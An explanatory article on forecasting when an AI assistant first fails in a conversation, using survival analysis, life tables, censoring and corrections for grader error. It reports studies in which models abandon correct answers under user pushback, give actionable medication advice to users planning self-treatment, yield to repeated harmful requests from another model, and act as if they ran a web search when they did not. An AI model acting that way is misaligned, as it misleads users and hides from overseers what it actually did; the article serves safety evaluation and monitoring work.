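# Forecasting the Chance That an AI Assistant Fails at a Given Turn

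## What a per-turn failure probability is

A per-turn failure probability is the chance that an AI assistant's reply at a given turn fails in a predefined way, such as by abandoning a correct answer or producing content the developer disallows. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, and turns are the unit of time. The mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event, such as a death or a machine breakdown, to happen. Here the event is the first failed reply.

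In an invented conversation, a user asks at turn 1 whether 91 is a prime number, and the assistant correctly replies that it is not, because 7 times 13 is 91. The user asks for the method at turn 2, sounds doubtful at turn 3, and insists at turn 4 that the answer is wrong. At turn 5 the user claims to teach mathematics, and at turn 6 adds that the whole department considers 91 prime. The assistant then agrees that it is prime. What chance of failure should a forecaster have given at turns 1, 5 and 6?

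Certainly not 0%, 0% and 100%, which would require knowing the outcome. A forecaster can only state how often conversations like this one go wrong at that point. Suppose that a large collection of similar conversations gives these (equally invented) figures:

| Turn | Chance of a first failure at this turn, if none so far | Chance of no failure through this turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.0% |
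| 2 | 1% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 2% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 10% | 78.8% |

The right forecasts were then 1% at turn 1, 5% at turn 5 and 10% at turn 6. The failure at turn 6 does not make the 10% forecast wrong, because the assistant gets through that turn in nine out of ten such conversations. A single conversation gives almost no evidence of how good a forecaster is.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

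The middle column of the table holds the hazard. A conversation is at risk at turn t if it has reached that turn without an earlier failure, and the hazard h(t) is the probability that the first failure comes at turn t, given that the conversation is at risk there. The last column holds the survival probability S(t), the probability of no failure through turn t. To come through turn 6 unharmed, a conversation must first come through turn 5 and then through turn 6 itself, so S(6) = S(5) × (1 − h(6)), or 0.876 × 0.90 = 0.788. Applying the same step all the way back to the first turn gives

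S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

that is, the product of (1 − h(u)) for u from 1 to t. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, use this formula for conversations in which a user pushes against a correct answer for up to eight rounds.

The product formula doesn't require turns to be independent. It holds however strongly one turn affects the next, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier turns having gone well. A constant h(t) across turns would be an extra assumption.

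"The chance of failing at turn 6" can mean two things. Once a conversation has reached turn 6 without a failure, the chance is h(6), or 10%. Before the conversation starts, the chance that its first failure will come at turn 6 is S(5) × h(6), about 8.8%, which is lower because some conversations fail earlier.

Suppose that the user had lost interest and left after turn 4. The forecaster would know only that any failure would have come after turn 4. Such a conversation is called censored, because observation stopped before anyone saw a failure. It provides four turns of evidence about the hazard, but it can't be counted as having survived six. Researchers also create censored conversations when they stop a test at a fixed length. Li and colleagues stop after eight rounds, and *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a work on training models that handle both images and text, has a limit of ten turns. *Evaluation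 of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) allows twenty steps, at each of which a model either keeps waiting for a larger reward or takes a smaller one and ends the run.

### Why small hazards matter

Even a hazard of 0.1% a turn adds up over a long conversation. The chance of at least one failure is about 2.0% over 20 turns (1 − 0.999^20) and about 9.5% over 100. At 1% a turn, the figures are 18% and 63%. Multiplying the hazard by the number of turns gives a close estimate while the total is small, but overestimates larger totals because a conversation can have only one first failure. A developer who wants no more than 1% of 20-turn conversations to contain a failure needs a hazard of about 0.05% a turn. To show whether the product meets that target, a test must be able to distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%.

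These calculations assume a constant hazard, which real systems may not have. In the waiting task of Bogdanov and colleagues, 17.6% of runs failed on average across the experimental conditions, and 6.2% failed at the first step. The hazard over the remaining nineteen steps therefore averaged about 0.7% per step. Applying the first step's 6.2% to all twenty steps would have predicted failure in 72% of runs.

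### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Published "failure rates" for conversations come in at least three forms, which can differ greatly. The hazard is the share of conversations that fail at a given turn, among those that reach it without a failure. Per-turn prevalence is the share of all assistant turns that are failures, including repeat failures in the same conversation. The per-conversation rate is the share of conversations with at least one failure.

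Jamil and Schmitt (2026) published enough counts in *TAF-MED* to calculate all three. They wrote 500 three-turn scripts in which a user with serious symptoms announces a plan to self-treat and asks for medication. They ran each script on eight models, producing 4,000 conversations and 12,000 replies. A reply failed if it gave guidance the user could act on. The test is deliberately hard, so its failure rates do not describe ordinary use, but the same arithmetic applies.

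Prevalence was 26.4% at turn 1, 63.0% at turn 2 and 53.1% at turn 3, or 47.5% over all replies. The per-conversation rate was 71.6%. The hazard, calculated from the counts, was 26.4% at turn 1, about 53% at turn 2 and about 17% at turn 3. The last two figures are approximate because the counts do not fully trace 31 conversations whose first reply fell between safe and unsafe. Prevalence at turn 3 was about three times the hazard. Nearly nine in ten of the unsafe replies at that turn came from conversations that had already failed.

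With the three prevalences in place of hazards, the survival formula predicts a failure in 87% of these conversations, but the true figure is 71.6%. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2, 495 returned to a safe one at turn 3. These recoveries lower prevalence at turn 3 but don't change the per-conversation rate, because the user already has the unsafe advice.

The share of safe replies at a given turn is an upper bound on the survival probability, which is the chance that a conversation has had no failure through that turn. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model press another copy with a harmful request. Depending on the model and the request, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies. Salmani and Lewis kept counting after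 the first unsafe reply, so these figures are one minus prevalence. A conversation with no failure through turn 51 must have a safe reply at turn 51, but a conversation with a safe reply at turn 51 may have failed earlier, so the survival probability may be far lower than 15–44%. The data show that replies become less safe under pressure, but not how many conversations had no unsafe reply.

Which number to use depends on the decision. Live monitoring requires the hazard, because someone deciding whether to step in before the next reply needs the risk for a conversation that has not yet failed. Applying the 53.1% prevalence to such a conversation at turn 3 of the medication test would overstate the risk threefold.

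Multiplying prevalence by the expected number of replies gives the expected number of bad ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate prevalence at OpenAI by sampling user turns uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations, generating a new reply to each with the model due for release, and grading only that reply. One failure they track is a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. After the release of GPT-5.4, they measured this in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, or about 352 incidents per million. Prevalence alone isn't enough to work out how many conversations were affected. If every conversation ran to 20 turns, the same prevalence would fit a per-conversation rate anywhere from 0.035%, if the affected conversations failed at every turn, to 0.70%, if no conversation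 failed more than once.

The per-conversation failure rate is the natural measure for comparing products, provided that the conversations are equally long. At the same hazard of 1% per turn, a product whose users send two messages has a failure in 2% of conversations, and one whose users send twenty has a failure in 18%. A fair comparison uses 1 − S(t) at the same t for both products, with similar users and requests. Jamil and Schmitt's fixed scripts meet that condition, and their results rank models differently by whole conversation than by first reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed less often than GPT-5.4 Mini at turn 1 (25.8% against 33.8%) but in more conversations overall (97.2% against 80.8%).

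### A forecast made once and a forecast that changes

A forecaster can set the whole hazard curve before the user types anything, based on the model, the product and the kind of user. This is enough to decide whether to release a model or how many reviewers to hire. The forecaster can instead make a new forecast at every turn using the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including the user message the assistant is about to answer. In the example about 91, a forecaster with only the opening curve gives 10% at turn 6 to every conversation still at risk, while one who reads the prefix can see the claim to teach mathematics and the appeal to the department, and may give a higher probability.

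The two kinds of forecast have to agree on average. Suppose half the conversations at risk at turn 6 contain such a claim and have a hazard of 18%, while the other half have a hazard of 2%. The hazard for the whole group is still 10%. Reading the prefix doesn't change the group's overall risk, but it shows which conversations are more likely to fail, which is the information a monitor needs.

An updated forecast can also cover several turns. If a conversation is clean through turn t, the chance of a failure within the next k turns is 1 − S(t + k)/S(t). In the invented table, a conversation that is clean through turn 4 has a 1 − 0.788/0.922, or about 14.5%, chance of failing at turn 5 or 6. Li and colleagues built a monitor on this formula with k = 2, using measures such as how much the user's latest message differs in meaning from the previous one. In a test on 140 conversations, it raised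 an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, and raised at least one alert in 19% of the 52 that did not. This is decent evidence that the conversation so far contains usable warning signs, though the test used one family of scripted challenges and replayed finished conversations, so nobody acted on the alerts.

### Where the methods come from

The oldest ancestor is the life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age among people who have reached it. *Survival Analysis, Overview*, an encyclopedia entry, places the basic technique before 1700. In 1958 Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, worked out how to estimate a survival curve when some subjects drop out of view, without assuming any particular shape for it. Their examples were patients who lose touch with the hospital after an operation and vacuum tubes that somebody breaks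 during a test. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, then let the hazard depend on measured characteristics of each subject, and included a version for time that moves in steps, which suits turns. (Cox's survival function is the probability of reaching time t, so his product stops one step earlier than the one above.)

A user who closes the window after four good replies resembles a patient who moves away four years after surgery. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan Meier Survival Curve* explains that treating all such patients as alive at the end of the study overstates survival. Counting short conversations as proof that long ones are safe makes the same mistake. But unlike the patient, who goes on living and will eventually die, the abandoned conversation has no fifth turn. S(20) is therefore partly hypothetical. It is the share of conversations that would be free of failure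 through turn 20 if they all lasted that long. The Kaplan-Meier method also needs departures to be unrelated to risk, an assumption that Kaplan and Meier thought "deserves careful scrutiny". Users who leave because the assistant is getting worse violate this assumption, and their departures are called informative endings.

### What makes the forecasting hard

Conversations differ greatly in length, and most are short. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models. About 67% had two user turns or fewer. Evidence about turn 20 therefore comes from the few users who stay that long, and they may not be typical.

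Many of the failures that matter most are also rare. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a sample of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure only if the true failure rate is about 0.003% or higher. A sample of that size with no failures therefore cannot rule out a rate of one in 100,000, which would mean about a thousand failures for a service handling a hundred million replies.

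Every rate applies to a particular base population of conversations, users and model versions, and that population keeps changing. Williams and colleagues advise reading their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, since new tools, world events and the season all change what people ask.

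## Defining the failure and recording it turn by turn

Before estimating a hazard, researchers must specify what counts as a failure, who decides whether a reply is one, which conversations are eligible, when timing starts, and whether observation stops at the first failure. These choices can change the estimate more than switching assistants would.

### What counts as a failure

Published definitions of failure differ. Li and colleagues define it as the first wrong answer after a correct one. Bogdanov and colleagues define it as a broken commitment, when a model that should keep waiting takes the smaller reward. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) defines it as a disallowed reply, meaning one that at least two of three graders score 4 or higher on a five-point compliance scale. A simple program can detect a broken commitment, but detecting a wrong answer requires an answer key, and detecting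 a disallowed reply requires judgement.

A definition of failure for factual questions should name the direction of the change, from correct to incorrect. In the conversation about whether 91 is prime, "the assistant changed its answer" is too broad, because it also covers an assistant that corrects a mistake after a user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object to the usual "flip rate" for this reason. *FIGS* (2026) raises a related problem with SYCON Bench, a test in which a model must hold a position over five rounds. The user in that test never offers a valid reason to change, so the test counts every change against the model and never penalizes stubbornness in the face of good evidence.

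The definition of a failure should also specify what the user does. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models, each consisting of a question, an answer already given, and one scripted line from the user. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 4.7 points when the user made a mild challenge that named no alternative. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite opinion raised the rate by 13.1 points and the mild challenge raised it by 21.7. The model rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, so a single "failure under pushback" rate would average over two different behaviours. The answer format also mattered, mostly for the challenges, where model rankings correlated at only 0.30 to 0.63 between formats.

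These figures are differences from a control, in which the same replay runs with the user's objection deleted. Models sometimes change their answers even without pushback, and Haiku 4.5's rate of doing so reached 26% on arithmetic problems. Subtracting the control rate is necessary to show that pushback causes failures, but a forecaster needs the total failure rate, whatever the cause.

### Eligible conversations and the start of the clock

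Li and colleagues keep only conversations whose initial answer is correct, and count time from the first follow-up, so their round 1 is the second turn of the conversation. Suppose an assistant answers the opening factual question correctly in 800 of 1,000 conversations, then gives a wrong answer at turn 2 in 80 of those 800. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the hazard at turn 2 is 80/800, or 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 gives 8%, which is misleading because 200 of the conversations began with a wrong answer and so could not change from correct to wrong at turn 2. If any wrong answer counts as a failure, the hazard is 20% at turn 1 and 10% at turn 2.

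The rule skews comparisons between models. A weaker model answers fewer hard questions correctly, so its eligible conversations are easier on average. Restricting the comparison to questions that every model answered correctly removes the problem but discards some data.

Even for a single model, the result depends on the mix of questions. In Huang and Zhang's test, the opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points across 240 moral questions, but by 91.7 points on the ten it had already answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly. A test made of clear-cut questions will therefore understate the risk for users whose questions are less clear-cut.

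A conversation's eligibility for the analysis must depend only on what is known when tracking begins. If failures tend to drive users away, selecting only conversations of at least ten turns discards most of the early failures and makes the first nine turns look far safer than they are.

In ordinary use, people object at different turns or not at all. Counting turns from the first objection aligns the conversations that contain one, but gives no forecast for the rest. It is usually simpler to count from the opening message and record the number of turns since the first objection as a feature (an input to the forecast).

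### First failures and repeated failures

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on SYCON Bench in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, with GPT-4o grading each reply. The benchmark has two separate measures. Turn of Flip is the average turn at which a model first abandons its expected position, and Number of Flips is the average number of times its position changes from one reply to the next. In the debate part of the test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it both averaged 1.03 flips, but Qwen first flipped later, at turn 3.65 on average, compared with 3.25 for Gemma.

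Number of Flips can be misleading on its own, because its formula gives zero flips both to a model that gives in at the first reply and never recovers and to a model that never gives in. Turn of Flip scores in the debate test range from 0.83 to 4.97 over five turns, so the average evidently counts a conversation with no flip as about 5 instead of treating it as censored. The score is best read as the number of turns, out of five, for which the model held its position, and it doesn't show whether the model would hold for a sixth.

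The event to forecast is the first failure when a single bad reply does the damage, and every failure when each bad reply adds harm. An analyst should not pool first and repeat failures into one hazard, however. Once the assistant has agreed that 91 is prime, that mistake is part of the input for its next reply, and the chance of another wrong answer may be quite different. The safest practice is to keep grading after a failure, record how many failures came before each turn, and estimate the hazard from only the turns with no earlier failures. A test that ends at the first failure, like the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, provides no data about recovery.

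### The turn-level table

The standard format for discrete-time survival data has one row for each turn at which a conversation is at risk. Here is an invented example with three conversations:

| Conversation | Turn | Features known before the reply | Failure | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no objections, 9-word message | 0 | |
| A | 2 | 1 objection, 14-word message | 0 | |
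| A | 3 | 2 objections, 31-word message | 1 | first failure |
| B | 1 | no objections, 22-word message | 0 | |
| B | 2 | no objections, 6-word message | 0 | user left |
| C | 1 | no objections, 17-word message | 0 | |
| C | 2 | 1 objection, 12-word message | 0 | |
| C | 3 | 1 objection, 40-word message | 0 | |
| C | 4 | 2 objections, 8-word message | 0 | test limit |

Conversation B has no row for turn 3 because there was no third reply to observe. Conversation A has no row for turn 4 because it was no longer at risk of a first failure. Each turn therefore has one row for each conversation still at risk: three at turn 1, three at turn 2, two at turn 3 and one at turn 4. Bogdanov and colleagues fit their hazard model to rows of this kind, with one per agent per step.

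The last column separates B, whose ending may be informative, from C, whose ending is not. An analyst who records both as "ended" can't tell them apart later. A real table also needs the model version, the date and the grader's version. Replies that nobody could grade need their own code, because recording them as 0 would count them as successes. Huang and Zhang exclude unreadable replies, then check whether giving them the worst possible labels would reverse their main results on fixed answer formats.

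Features may use only the prefix and whatever else was known before the reply. This rule is easy to break by accident. The length of the reply, an apology in it, or a summary of the user's mood written by someone who read the whole conversation can all contain information about the outcome. So can the total number of turns. If records stop at the first failure, short conversations contain more failures per turn, and a model given the final length will appear to predict them very well. That apparent accuracy disappears in live use, where the final length isn't known yet. One of Li and colleagues' measures follows the rule by comparing the user's new message with the conversation up to the previous reply. A grade for an earlier reply is also allowed if the grader will finish before the next forecast is due.

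### What grader errors do to a small rate

Most replies in ordinary use have no answer key, so a language model usually grades them. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies it flags.

If the true hazard is 0.1%, 100 of every 100,000 replies in conversations at risk are failures. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of only 0.5% would flag 90 of them, along with about 500 of the 99,900 acceptable replies. The observed rate would therefore be 0.59%, almost six times the true one, and about 15% of the flagged replies would be failures.

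Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, faced this problem at Pinterest, where a model has graded samples of content every day for over a year. They calculate that if 0.1% of content violates policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. A grader that misses 10% of violations lowers the measured rate by only 10%, but false positives can multiply a small rate many times over. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader's instructions to keep false positives low while still catching a minimum share of violations. When the measured rate jumps, the team grades the same items again and sends the flags that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the rise as real.

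Some apparent grader errors are disagreements about the definition of failure. In *Eval-Pair Matrix (2026)*, a study of graders that check answers against source documents, human reviewers examined 25 flags that the automatic labels had marked as false positives. None was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases the grader had found a real error of a kind the labels didn't cover, and in two others the label was wrong. Reading a few dozen flags by hand before calculating any error rates is an easy way to find such mismatches.

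### Correcting the observed rate

Write h for the true hazard, s for sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and q for the observed rate of flags among conversations at risk. Flags come from real failures and from acceptable replies, so

q = s × h + f × (1 − h) = f + (s − f) × h.

Solving for h gives the correction:

h = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.1%, the correct rate. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for disease screening. It corrects per-turn prevalence when applied to all replies instead of those in conversations at risk.

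*Noisy but Valid (2026)* also uses this relation to convert a safety target into a limit on the flag rate. With this grader, a true hazard of 0.1% produces flags on 0.590% of replies, and a hazard of 0.05% produces flags on 0.545%. To tell these hazards apart, a developer must detect a difference of 0.045 percentage points in the flag rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests the correction on rates of correct answers. Its simulations used a grader that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels for measuring the grader's errors. Over 10,000 repetitions, 95% confidence intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, where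 people compare two models' answers, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials for six models. But these intervals spanned 18 to 27 percentage points, which is far too wide for a rare failure.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)*, for example, used a GPT-5.4 grader to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The grader was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study computed intervals by resampling whole papers, since pairs from one paper are related. Intervals for turn-level data should likewise be computed by resampling whole conversations. But with only three errors in 94 pairs, the false-positive rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 9%, which is precise enough for studying a common event but useless for a hazard of 0.1%.

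### When the correction becomes unstable

If the grader is barely better than chance, s − f is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a severe example, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. The raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was Mistral Large, and its equivalent of s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that no longer excluded zero, but it ran from −64 to +53 points.

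When failures are rare, q and f are nearly equal, so the correction is unstable even with a good grader. In the running example, using 0.4% for f instead of 0.5% raises the corrected hazard from 0.1% to 0.21%, and using 0.6% makes it negative. An error in sensitivity matters much less. Using 80% instead of 90% gives a corrected hazard of 0.11%.

The approximate variance of the corrected hazard, which both Lee and colleagues and Dobi and colleagues give, shows why:

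Var(h) ≈ [Var(q) + h² × Var(s) + (1 − h)² × Var(f)] / (s − f)².

When h is 0.1%, uncertainty about s is multiplied by one millionth and uncertainty about f by almost one, so human labels should go mainly to acceptable replies. Estimating the corrected hazard to within 0.05 percentage points (a 95% interval) still takes about 95,000 labeled acceptable replies, even if we ignore all other uncertainty.

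If correcting the grader takes that many human labels, it may not be worth doing. A random sample of 95,000 human-labelled replies would give the hazard to within about 0.02 points without any grader. Lee and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena made the corrected estimate more precise than using the human labels directly, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

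Newer methods help somewhat. One of them, prediction-powered inference, starts from the raw rate and subtracts the average difference between grader and human labels in a hand-checked sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for large samples it has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But Lee and colleagues show that it is biased when the true failure rate differs between the hand-checked sample and the data of interest. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. This matters if the hand-checked replies come mostly from early turns.

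Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, while confining the error rates to a plausible range. In tests that included toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also divided the data by the grader's confidence. These gains are useful but don't solve the problem of rare failures. Under their variance formula for the version without limits on the error rates, unlimited flags from the grader in the running example would reduce the variance by only 14% compared with the human labels alone.

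Such a grader is better used to choose which replies people read. Checking all 590 flags by hand would confirm about 90 failures, and dividing that count by the grader's sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 failures in 100,000 replies, with sampling error of roughly 20 either way. This takes 590 human labels instead of 95,000. The sensitivity must still be estimated, which is difficult because the ten missed failures are hard to find among 99,410 unflagged replies. Running the grader on known failures gives an estimate, but it will be too high if those failures are more obvious than the ones in ordinary use.

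The human labels must also be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy (2026)* points out that if people mislabel replies, the measured sensitivity and false-positive rate describe agreement with those people instead of with the truth. Judged against experts' labels in one of Pinterest's policy areas, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate was 2.7 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer. The reviewer's rate was therefore at least 2.7%, on a test set that may be harder than ordinary content. Labels from a reviewer with that false-positive rate cannot establish that a grader's rate is 0.5%.

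Taking a majority vote among three graders helps less when they make the same mistakes, as real graders tend to. If their errors were independent, a vote among three graders like the one above would cut false positives from 0.5% to less than 0.01%. At Pinterest, however, a three-model majority only matched the lowest false-positive rate among its members in one policy area, and in another it was about a point worse than the best single model.

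### How wrong flags distort the group at risk

If recording stops at a conversation's first flag, a false flag ends the record of a conversation that has not failed. Over 20 turns, the grader in the example will wrongly flag 9.5% of conversations that never fail (1 − 0.995^20). The record will show failures in 11.2% of all conversations, when the true rate is 2.0%.

Correcting the rate at each turn before multiplying brings the survival probability at turn 20 from 88.8% back to 98.0%. The correction can't restore the missing rows, most of which come from late turns, where data are already scarce. It also can't remove selection bias if the grader wrongly flags failures mainly in heated conversations and those conversations are more likely to fail later. The conversations left in the table will then be safer than the population they represent. When the grader misses a failure, the conversation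 stays in the table, and if the assistant repeats the mistake at the next turn, the record shows the first failure a turn late.

Grader error rates that vary by turn can create a false trend in the estimated hazard. Suppose the true hazard stays at 0.1% but the grader's false-positive rate rises from 0.5% at turn 1 to 0.7% at turn 20, perhaps because long conversations are harder to grade. An analyst who uses 0.5% throughout will estimate that the hazard has tripled, to 0.32%. Hand-checked replies should therefore come from late turns as well as early ones.

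In a test, testers should let the conversation and the grading continue after a flag, and close the record only when a person confirms the failure. In a live product, a monitor may stop the conversation as soon as it raises a flag. If a reviewer then finds that the reply was acceptable, the row should have a 0 for failure and "stopped by monitor" as the reason for ending. The conversation is censored at that turn, and the censoring is informative because the monitor stops the conversations that look most dangerous.

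## Estimating the hazard from conversations of different lengths

When failures are labelled turn by turn, estimating the hazard is mostly counting. The hard part is deciding what to assume about users who left early.

### A life table

Suppose a developer has logs of 1,000 conversations (invented, like the earlier examples), none longer than four turns.

| Turn | At risk | First failures | Ended after this turn without a failure | Hazard | No failure through this turn |
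|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 480 | 2% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 10 | 240 | 2% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 10 | 140 | 4% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 100 | 8 | 92 | 8% | 84.8% |

Of the 1,000 conversations at turn 1, 20 fail and 480 end without failing, which leaves 500 at risk at turn 2. The hazard at each turn is the number of first failures divided by the number at risk. Multiplying the chances of not failing at each turn, as before, gives the Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival in the last column. The estimated chance of a failure within four turns is 15.2%. This is the share of conversations that would fail if every one lasted four turns and endings were unrelated to risk.

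From the same table, an analyst might also divide the 48 failures by all 1,000 conversations, which gives 4.8%. This is the share of conversations that had a failure, given how soon people left, and it is the right figure for counting affected conversations. It doesn't give the risk for someone about to have a four-turn conversation, because half of the 1,000 conversations never reached turn 2.

The other figure, 34.3%, comes from discarding the 860 conversations that ended early without a failure. That leaves 48 failures and 92 conversations that got through all four turns, so the rate is 48/140. This rate isn't useful because the rule removes only successes. A conversation that stopped after turn 1 stays in the data if it failed and is dropped if it went well. The mistake is easy to make because "drop incomplete conversations" sounds like ordinary data cleaning.

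Unlike logs of ordinary use, fixed-length tests such as those of Li and colleagues, Bogdanov and colleagues and *SaFeR-Steer* avoid the problem by design. Every run stays at risk until it fails or reaches the common limit, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate at each turn is the share of runs that have not yet failed.

### Where the formula comes from

Dividing failures by conversations at risk gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of h(t) that makes the observed data most probable. A conversation that fails at turn 3 has probability (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3). One that ends after turn 2 without a failure contributes only (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)), because nobody knows what would have come next. Write n(t) for the number at risk at turn t and d(t) for the number of first failures there. Multiplying over all conversations collects d(t) factors of h(t) and n(t) − d(t) factors of 1 − h(t)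 at each turn:

L = product over t of h(t)^d(t) × (1 − h(t))^(n(t) − d(t)).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to h(t) to zero gives

d(t)/h(t) = (n(t) − d(t))/(1 − h(t)), and so h(t) = d(t)/n(t).

The full probability of the logs also includes a factor for each user's decision to stay or leave after a clean reply. These factors depend on the chances of leaving, not on h(t), so they don't affect the estimate of h(t). However, h(t) here is the hazard among conversations that reach turn t, and it may not describe those that ended earlier.

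Each estimated hazard is a proportion, with a standard error of √(h(t)(1 − h(t))/n(t)). In the table, the standard errors are 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.7 percentage points at turns 1 to 4. For the survival probability, the usual approximation is Greenwood's formula:

SE(S(t)) ≈ S(t) × √(sum over u from 1 to t of d(u)/[n(u)(n(u) − d(u))]).

At turn 4 this gives 2.8 points, so a 95% interval for the 15.2% runs from about 10% to 21%. Turn 4 alone supplies 79% of the variance, because only 100 conversations got that far. Another thousand one-turn conversations would barely narrow the interval. (At a turn with no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd, and rare failures need the methods of a later section.)

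Greenwood's formula accounts for turns following one another within a conversation, but not for the same person appearing in many conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about 1.04 million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, or roughly five per address. If a few users push the assistant much harder than everyone else, the data contain less independent evidence than the number of conversations suggests. Resampling users, and keeping all of each user's conversations together, gives more accurate confidence intervals.

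### When endings are related to risk

The 15.2% figure is the risk of a four-turn conversation only if the 480 people who left after turn 1 would have seen failures at turn 2 as often as the 500 who stayed. Suppose instead that their turn-2 hazard would have been 6%, perhaps because they left after a poor first reply. They would then have had 28.8 failures on average. Adding the 10 observed among those who stayed gives 38.8 failures in 980 conversations, a hazard of about 4.0% rather than 2%.

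The failure labels can't show this, because the 480 never sent a second message. Collecting more data of the same kind won't reduce the bias.

The error can also go the other way. Many people leave because they got what they wanted, and those who stay may be the ones with difficult problems. *Informative Censoring* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this effect can be in a study of 441 COVID-19 patients in New York who had received convalescent plasma. Hospitals sent recovering patients home, so those who remained were increasingly the sickest. Treating each discharge as ordinary censoring gave an estimated 30-day mortality of 43.1%, whereas the true figure was 24.0%. The researchers could establish the true figure from death records, but chat logs have no equivalent.

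Both kinds of departure probably occur in most products, and their effects may not cancel out. Some evidence suggests that long conversations differ in content from short ones. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) examined LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with various models. Conversations in which the user commented on an earlier reply averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole collection. Part of that gap arises because a comment can't come before turn 2 and a longer conversation gives the user more chances to make one. Even so, data from late turns come disproportionately from users who react to what the assistant wrote.

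When a conversation ends can be related to its risk of failure even if no one leaves because of that risk. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, describe a population with a high-risk and a low-risk group. Within each group, the time of failure and the time of leaving are unrelated, but in the high-risk group both tend to come early. Pooling the groups therefore makes early leaving a sign of high risk. If the analyst knows which group each conversation belongs to, they can remove the problem by making a separate life table for each group.

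### The hazard among those who stay, and the hazard if everyone had stayed

This matters little for live monitoring, because a monitor forecasts turn 2 only after the user has sent a second message. Among conversations that reach that point, the hazard is 2%. Estimating it requires no assumption about the users who left after turn 1, but the forecast holds only if people keep leaving in the same pattern. If a redesign persuaded all 480 of those users to send a second message, and their hazard was 6%, the monitored hazard at turn 2 would rise from 2% to 4% without any change in the assistant.

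Other decisions need the hazard that would apply if everyone had continued. Examples are comparing two products whose users leave at different rates and predicting the effect of that redesign. Clinical statisticians call this a hypothetical estimand. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* (Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues, 2025) studies the version used in drug trials, where the aim is to learn what would have happened if no patient had stopped or switched treatment.

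Medical statisticians have long argued about whether such quantities are worth estimating. The argument depends on the difference between censoring and a competing event, which makes the event of interest impossible. A test that stops at turn 10 censors the conversation, because the next reply would have come if the test had continued. When a user closes the window for good, that is closer to a competing event, because there is no next reply that could fail.

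With competing events, the standard summary is the cumulative incidence, the share of conversations that have failed by turn t given that some people leave first. It adds up, over turns, the share of all conversations that are still at risk times the hazard:

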